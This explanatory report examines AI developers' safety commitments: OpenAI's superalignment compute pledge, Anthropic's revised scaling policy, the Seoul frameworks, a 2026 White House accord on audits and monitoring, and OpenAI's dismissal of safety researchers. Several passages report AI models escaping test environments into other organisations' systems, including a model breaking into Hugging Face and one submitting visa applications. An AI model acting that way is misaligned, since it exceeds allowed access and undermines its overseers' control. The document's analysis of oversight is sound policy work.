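OpenAI leads this group on the commitments but comes fifth in the 2025 Index, while IBM is last on the commitments and first in the Index. A large developer can do well on the White House commitments by publishing policies and test results, but the Index also scores disclosure of how the company built its model and who uses it. Frontier developers guard this information because rivals could use it. Google told the Index team that figures for computing power could expose trade secrets, and Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators.

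### What stays hidden

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models. They averaged 15% on the properties of the training data, such as its size and languages. They averaged 25% on usage data and 26% on computing power.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a model scored well because it had memorised the questions.

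In the White House study, 11 of 16 companies scored zero for weight security. The Index covers only two of those 11, IBM and Meta, and only IBM now describes how it protects its weights. Wan and colleagues compare the 11 zeros with the 8 of 13 companies in the Index that now describe their protections, and write that some companies disclosed their measures because of the Index. But the comparison shows new disclosure by only one of the 11. Of the other seven companies that describe their protections, three (AI21 Labs, Mistral and Writer) had never signed the White House commitments, and four already had at least one point for weight security.

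The Index depends heavily on companies' willingness to answer. In 2024 the team began asking them to submit reports, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of that year's rise. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 14 of the 19 companies that the team contacted in 2024 (74%) agreed to submit a report, but only 7 of 23 (30%) did in 2025.

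Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had all signed the White House commitments, were among those that declined. One company the team approached said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team used public information to write reports for six companies that submitted nothing, including Anthropic and xAI. On average, these six scored about half as much as the companies that wrote their own. Part of the difference arises because a company can report information that outsiders couldn't have found, but companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general.

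Neither measure would reveal a hidden model, since both score companies on publicly known models. The Index team expected to publish a 2026 edition, but none had appeared by early December 2026.

A narrower report, the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), tracks how well 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release. Its two authors reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They found that progress was uneven and that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure.

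## OpenAI's compute pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause

The White House commitments were mostly too vague to test, but two of the companies that signed them made more definite promises the same year. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI, and Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

### Twenty per cent of an unknown total

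In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes its pledge of computing power twice. The opening lines promise the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips). Further down, OpenAI spread the same 20% over four years, said it was for solving superintelligence alignment, and said it expected many teams to contribute.

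In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date", though many people remember the pledge as a fifth of all its compute. If the company had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 over the next four years, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 2% of what it used.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to the promised share. The team's chips came from a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for more. Most of these people thought the shortage got worse after November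 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and lost his influence, though one said it had existed from the start. All of them were anonymous, but their account matches Leike's.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company defended the reorganisation by saying it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm so that they would not be isolated. That may be a sensible way to run a laboratory, but it also eliminated the one group whose share of compute an insider could easily have measured.

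Five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it still planned to honour the pledge (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it did, and that the 20% would go to safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024). He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company. Altman repeated this the next day in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

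OpenAI is right that the 2023 announcement mentioned many teams, but those teams were to contribute to superintelligence alignment. The announcement described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional. A pledge that covers all "safety efforts" is much easier to keep than one limited to superintelligence alignment.

### Why nobody could check the pledge

Even if a leak had shown that OpenAI spent 3 units of compute on superintelligence alignment in the first year, outsiders could not have judged whether that was enough, because OpenAI kept its total compute private.

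| Compute secured by July 2023 | Pledged over four years | Even yearly share | 3 units in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 12 | 3 | On schedule |
| 200 units | 40 | 10 | Less than a third of an even share |

Even the second row doesn't prove a breach. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Three units out of 200 is 1.5%, which fits the second schedule. To check the pledge, an outsider would therefore need the total, the amount spent, the timetable and a list of the projects that counted. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still keep its word, although the team widely associated with the pledge closed long ago.

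In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Unlike the earlier 20%, this figure measures the compute used to monitor models at work. It would hardly count towards the pledge as originally worded, but it probably would under Altman's wording.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

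In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling", delay new releases, or both, if its models became more capable faster than it could meet its own security and testing requirements. These requirements depended on a model's AI Safety Level (ASL), a system loosely copied from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

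The policy also described how Anthropic would decide when to stop training. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips, and at least every three months. It would set the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If a model was just below the warning level at one test, its effective compute could then increase fourfold before the next test without reaching the danger level. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It would resume only once the safeguards were in place or the warning proved to be a false alarm.

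In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic wrote that it could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to other companies' dangerous models, because that reasoning leads to a race to the bottom. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, but only after consulting governments. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's proposals, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

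Only Anthropic could see whether it was following these public rules. In October 2024 it reported some lapses in its public log of changes to the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and it deserves credit for admitting lapses that outsiders would probably never have discovered.

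Anthropic also kept changing the rules. The October 2024 version extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed work, and dropped the sixfold buffer, because nobody could measure it reliably. In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level before it had models at the level below. In May, the month it first used ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic explained each change and kept the central promise in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

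### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits that promise. Anthropic instead separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It now promises to delay a model only in certain circumstances that depend on its rivals.

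| When Anthropic's safeguards aren't good enough | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay until the safeguards are ready or the lead is gone |
| All close rivals have shown that their models are safe | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival is careless, or nobody can tell | Pause | No promise to delay |

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

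The last row is the most important for a race between secretive companies. The new policy requires Anthropic to pause only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that every close competitor is safe, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information. A rival with an unreleased model, as OpenAI had in the summer of 2026, could make it impossible to establish either condition. The policy therefore requires less of Anthropic the more companies hide from each other. Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes, as it made clear in an update that April, but it could do that without a policy.

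In other ways, Anthropic discloses more under the new policy than under the old one. It promised a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. These reports also cover internally deployed models that pose significant extra risks, including any that do large-scale research on their own. The White House commitments required no public report on such models. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve any report that relies heavily on the risks rivals already pose to justify going ahead.

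Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but since April 2026 the trust has had to approve them. Another outsider checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The revision weakened the promise but strengthened the checks on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has the appendix on competitors.

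### The cost of stopping alone

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were less decisive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were out by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

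Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the later levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would go against the spirit of the policy. This is a fair point, and it exposes a weakness in the original policy. In 2023 Anthropic had left ASL-4 and above undefined, so for the most dangerous models it had promised to obey rules it would write later.

The company also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of regulation.

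Suppose, for illustration, that a careless rival has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic has an independent 2% chance. The total risk is 11.8% if both continue and 10% if Anthropic stops. Stopping alone therefore makes the world less safe only if Anthropic's presence would have reduced the rival's risk to below about 8.2%. That is possible, for example if the rival copies Anthropic's safeguards or if a leading company has more influence over new laws. But if Anthropic's own risk were also 10%, its presence would have to eliminate the rival's risk entirely just to keep the total at 10%. The argument against stopping alone therefore gets weaker as Anthropic's safeguards get worse, and Anthropic wrote the pause for times when those safeguards are inadequate.

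### Whether a public revision breaks a promise

The case that Anthropic kept its word relies on its original 2023 policy. Anthropic wrote there that the policy would change, that the board had to approve each change after consulting the trust, and that the company had to publish each change before it took effect. The company kept this procedure in later versions and publicly announced the rewrite and its reasons. It also rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it did not withdraw the promise to excuse a breach. On this view, a conditional promise is broken only if the condition is met and the promiser doesn't act.

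Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely disagree, and that some of them have concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. The 2023 text also supports these critics. Anthropic had said it expected most changes to be incremental, but it called this one a comprehensive rewrite, and no emergency of the kind it had described was under way. It had also anticipated competition, since the footnote warned against using rivals as an excuse. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also describes the original as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Such a commitment is useful only when pausing is against the company's interests, and a company that can withdraw it as that point approaches has told the public its intentions rather than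 made a promise.

Anthropic probably did not break its policy, because the policy allowed the company to rewrite it. But Anthropic had presented the pause to a government as the policy's most notable feature, and people who relied on that have reason to feel misled. The company changed its promise publicly, and no outsider could stop it. OpenAI never formally withdrew its pledge, which failed instead because no outsider could tell whether the company was keeping it.

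On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, signatories to a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. On 24 November, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported more than 1,000 signatures.

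The number of signatures shows how far trust had fallen, but it doesn't measure how safe the company is. Anyone can confirm that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by comparing two documents. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic is racing, because that depends on what it does with its unreleased models.

Anthropic has answered the charge of hypocrisy by saying it wants everyone to slow down together. In June it called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Amodei's plan, published twelve days after the statement, includes a rule much like Anthropic's 2023 promise, but it would be a law and bind competitors too. Critics can reply that the company gave up the promise without waiting for the law.

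### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had already agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would decide what level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If no safeguard was good enough, it would not develop or deploy the model.

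Outsiders could check whether a company had met this deadline by looking for its published framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit began. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days around the Paris meeting, while xAI produced only a draft. Mistral and China's Zhipu AI were among those that missed the deadline. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress at the time, listing tests with METR and Apollo Research, public rewards for finding security faults, and an invitation to safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models.

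Judging what the frameworks contained was harder, because the companies had set their own thresholds and the agreement appointed no one to decide whether they were strict enough. Anthropic's 2026 revision also fits poorly with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable, because that promise had no exception for companies with careless rivals. Anthropic might answer that it may define intolerable risk in light of what others are doing, but a company with enough freedom to set the definition could never break the promise.

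By July 2026 a company could have a framework and still have a poor reputation for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which graded nine companies on their safety work as a whole, gave failing marks to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, with Mistral last. xAI and Mistral had both signed in Seoul. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed their own earlier bans on military uses of their models.

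Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their weights and let customers add whatever safety controls they need (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). The complaint is reasonable for measures of how tightly a developer controls its model, but it hardly excuses missing the Seoul deadline, since a company that releases its weights can still publish its thresholds.

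Frameworks can still affect what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* raised concerns about the company's models, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI paused some frontier training that month, while Anthropic saw no need to, according to Constantin. Anthropic was the company best known for promising to pause, but the models that had broken into another company's systems were OpenAI's.

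Both companies have since asked for rules that would also bind their rivals. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share. California, New York and the European Union already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, though developers can still rewrite them.

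## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six competing companies signed the same page of promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the company signatories as four chief executives (Amodei of Anthropic, Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta), OpenAI's president, Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. xAI belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and the White House now names SpaceX as the participant. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

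The White House Accord on Super Intelligence concerns frontier AI in general, despite its name. On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

### The four layers

The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to GoodAI's scenario, in which each developer treats safety as its own concern. But the companies also promise to set up four layers of controls and audits. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives the fullest account of the wording.

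The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They have to cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino points out that three signatories had recently admitted to such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar escapes.

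In the second layer, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

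The first layer covers training, so it applies to models the public has never heard of, unlike the 2023 promises about testing. The clause on hacking also seems to cover OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which broke into Hugging Face during a test. But a company could take the word "deployment" to mean release to customers, as the fictional OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, and then leave a finished model unmonitored while its own researchers use it.

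A more basic weakness of the audit is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what each control is intended to do. Suppose a company's control is to check twice a year whether its models will help with chemical weapons, using twenty easy questions. The company passes if it asks those questions on schedule.

### What the accord leaves out

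The accord sets no penalty for breaking it and puts nobody in charge of enforcing it. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to publish them. The 2023 commitments went further on disclosure, since they included public reports on released models. All the signatories except xAI had made that earlier promise.

The auditor can't stop a release. The board committee probably could, since directors can overrule managers, but the accord sets no level of risk at which the committee would have to stop one.

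The government has no such power either. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies can voluntarily give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at cyberattacks, but the agencies can't block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Three weeks before the accord, a coalition of advocates urged Trump to publish the framework for these reviews (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

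### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared the accord to "a constitution". People can take a government to court for violating a constitution, but no court can order a company to comply with the accord, even though breaking it would be wrong.

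A moral obligation can still influence a company that cares about its reputation. The leaders signed in their own names, so they would find it harder to disown the accord than a policy their predecessors had written. But the accord gives outsiders no way to discover a breach.

The accord's promises might be enforceable indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has done so against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A company that announced an audit but never commissioned one might face a similar case. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust", the word the accord uses.

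The phrase also does little to reassure rivals. An auditor who reports to OpenAI's board gives Anthropic no reason to believe that OpenAI is being careful, unless OpenAI decides to share the report.

### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice-chairs include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's science advisers to report on the risks (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

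The task force is the closest the accord has to an enforcement body. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and another vice-chair, is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems. However, the first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and one of the task force's purposes is to prevent "overregulation", according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

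The task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders told all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The accord doesn't require companies to notify anyone, so this warning went beyond what they had signed. The government might be able to pressure a company without a law, for example as a customer, but the warning named no consequence, so its effect is hard to judge until a company ignores it.

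The accord contained no dates. On 3 December, the task force met the six companies and the White House published five deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Nothing, unless the company describes the team |
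| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping the accord | Perhaps that the meeting took place |

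The plans due in December should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and companies should also publish a process for keeping models out of systems they aren't meant to enter (The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026).

These promises are much easier to check than most of those from 2023, because they set a deadline of December 31 for announcing a roadmap. But the audit itself has no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor in December and still have no report at the end of 2027.

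The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to apply. A company might ask its new auditor to help write those standards, and the auditor would then be checking its own work.

### Who audits the auditors

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the accord leaves AI companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Brookings Institution, 2026). In the example of the twenty easy questions, even a completely honest auditor would have to pass the company, because the fault is in the control that the company chose.

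In *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Avani Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope, find nothing wrong within it and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for approval of the whole system. The same auditor might also have helped design the controls.

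Desai wants auditors to disclose their business relationships with a developer before they start, use defined criteria, and have others review the quality of their work. She also notes that an audit needs both technical evaluators' understanding of how models behave and professional auditors' skill in examining a company's controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

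Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells audits of this kind. If companies had to use accredited auditors, firms like hers would gain business, and small research groups that know more about AI might lose it. Her preference for accreditation should therefore be treated with care, but anyone can confirm the gap she describes by reading the accord. Her competitors see an opportunity too. The accounting firm EY was already advising company directors in early November, in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

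The accord also doesn't prevent a company from secretly hiring several auditors and publishing only the most favorable report. Suppose each auditor has an 80% chance of noticing that a company's controls are weak. If the company hires one auditor, it has a 20% chance of getting a clean report. If it hires three, and they make their mistakes independently, its chance of getting at least one clean report rises to 49%. A company could remove the suspicion that it had done this by naming its auditor before the work begins.

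Financial audits have a similar problem, since companies pay the firms that check their accounts. But those firms apply accounting rules that their clients didn't write, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a body to inspect auditors and limited the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. Clayton knows this system well from running the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it. The accord includes a board committee like the ones that oversee financial audits, but none of these rules for the auditors.

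### The case for the accord

The signatories agreed to the accord about eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, with deadlines nine weeks later. Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier models. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

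Rivals also made the same promises at the same time, so none has to fear being the only one paying for auditors. Zuckerberg stressed that the companies had agreed on several layers of auditing and that the public needed to be confident the technology worked as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The companies will also meet regularly to update their safety standards, and cooperation begins in roughly the same way in GoodAI's collaborative future.

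Good audits might strengthen promises the companies have made elsewhere. Anthropic's current promise to delay a model depends partly on evidence about its rivals' safety, and Anthropic expects to lack that evidence in many cases. Detailed public audits of OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX could supply some of it, which would leave Anthropic less freedom to go ahead without a delay.

The accord could lead to binding rules. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei called the accord only "a start". The plan he published two months later also included outside evaluators, but it would give the government power to block dangerous models. A company that already pays for an auditor has less to lose from a law that requires one, and it might welcome a law that made Amazon and Microsoft pay for one too.

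Opponents of regulation could also cite the accord as proof that no law is needed. The speed of the agreement is a good reason to have it now, but a weaker reason to rely on it in a year. The argument about agreement among rivals is stronger, although it holds fully only if the companies can see each other's results.

### A test for 2027

All five deadlines will have passed by February 2027. Anyone can then use what each company has published to judge whether the accord is more than public relations.

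| Fact to look for | Good sign | Weak sign |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's name | The company names the auditor before the work starts and discloses their other business together | The company mentions an unnamed "independent firm" |
| The scope | The report lists the risks and models the auditor examined, the standard it applied and what it left out | The report states only that controls are operating as intended |
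| Access to unreleased models | The auditor tested the most capable model in internal use | The auditor tested public products or read the company's documents |
| Who pays | A shared fund pays, or the company pays a fixed fee and can't cancel after a bad result | The company can dismiss the auditor at any time |
| Who sees the report | The public sees the main findings and a government agency sees everything | Only the board sees it |

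Auditors' access to unreleased models is especially important in a race between secretive companies. Even an excellent audit of OpenAI's public models in June 2026 would have missed the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. An auditor could state how many models more powerful than its public ones a company was using internally, and since when, without revealing how any of them worked.

A company may have good reasons to keep parts of a report private, such as the description of an unfixed security flaw. The auditor could then confirm in public that the published summary is fair.

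Anthropic and OpenAI already have agreements with outside evaluators, so either company could name one of those evaluators as its auditor without changing much. A detailed audit of a company that had no such agreement would be better evidence that the accord made a difference.

Desai argues that the real test of independence comes when an auditor finds something the developer would rather not hear. The most convincing evidence would therefore be a published finding that embarrassed the company, followed by a delayed release or a repaired control. Six favourable reports would be inconclusive, because lenient auditors would write them whether or not the companies were safe.

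## What staff and outside evaluators may tell the public

Much of what the public knows about hidden AI research comes from people inside the companies. Kahn's account of OpenAI's compute pledge and Mills's account of the unreleased models both relied on anonymous staff. Embedded evaluators see similar information with the company's permission, and they usually plan to publish, unlike an auditor under the White House accord, who reports to the company's board. But staff and evaluators both agree to keep secrets, so what the public learns depends on what those agreements forbid and what happens to people accused of breaking them.

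### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as pay. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former staff who said little had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

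Daniel Kokotajlo, who later forecast that companies would train AGI in secret, left OpenAI that April and refused to sign. He expected the refusal to cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

The news site Vox revealed the terms in May. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The last point proves little, because the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out. OpenAI then dropped the clause and told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

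In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. Kokotajlo was one of them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections deal mainly with illegal acts, whereas no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
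- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would have to judge when the other routes had failed. OpenAI largely met the first request, for former staff only, by changing its exit agreements. Those changes did not settle what current staff could tell outsiders, which was the issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two years later.

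### The dismissals of October 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to study the incident. Balesni was also trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning and spot bad behaviour. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

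OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three for their safety work and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns.

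The researchers gave their side on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they acted within the company's working norms and did not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required.

Korbak's case is the most directly relevant to outside evaluation. He said OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The researchers argue in the letter that nobody had run an investigation like this before and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". They say Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood, and that METR could not have trusted the investigation without close communication.

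Balesni's work also required him to talk to outsiders, because companies can't agree on a common limit without discussing it. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He later wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

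Wang's case had little to do with evaluators. She said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email as the reason. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

All three also deny leaking to *The Information*, which published an article on 1 September about worries that OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor. They say they had no motive to leak, because the article damaged their attempts to get companies to limit such designs.

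In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But according to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told another reporter that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that such sharing was at least part of the complaint. OpenAI did not identify the policies or the information involved.

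Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have sent METR something that OpenAI considered off limits while believing he was allowed to. OpenAI's silence about the details doesn't prove retaliation, because employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals in public. However, the company calls its policies clear, while the researchers say it was still writing some of them. OpenAI could help settle this point by publishing the relevant rules and the dates they took effect, without revealing what anyone shared.

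How the dismissals affect other OpenAI employees depends more on what they think the reason was than on the company's real reason. An engineer who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may share nothing with METR if it is unclear which documents are allowed. Knowing exactly which ones METR may see would let the engineer share those and withhold the rest. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

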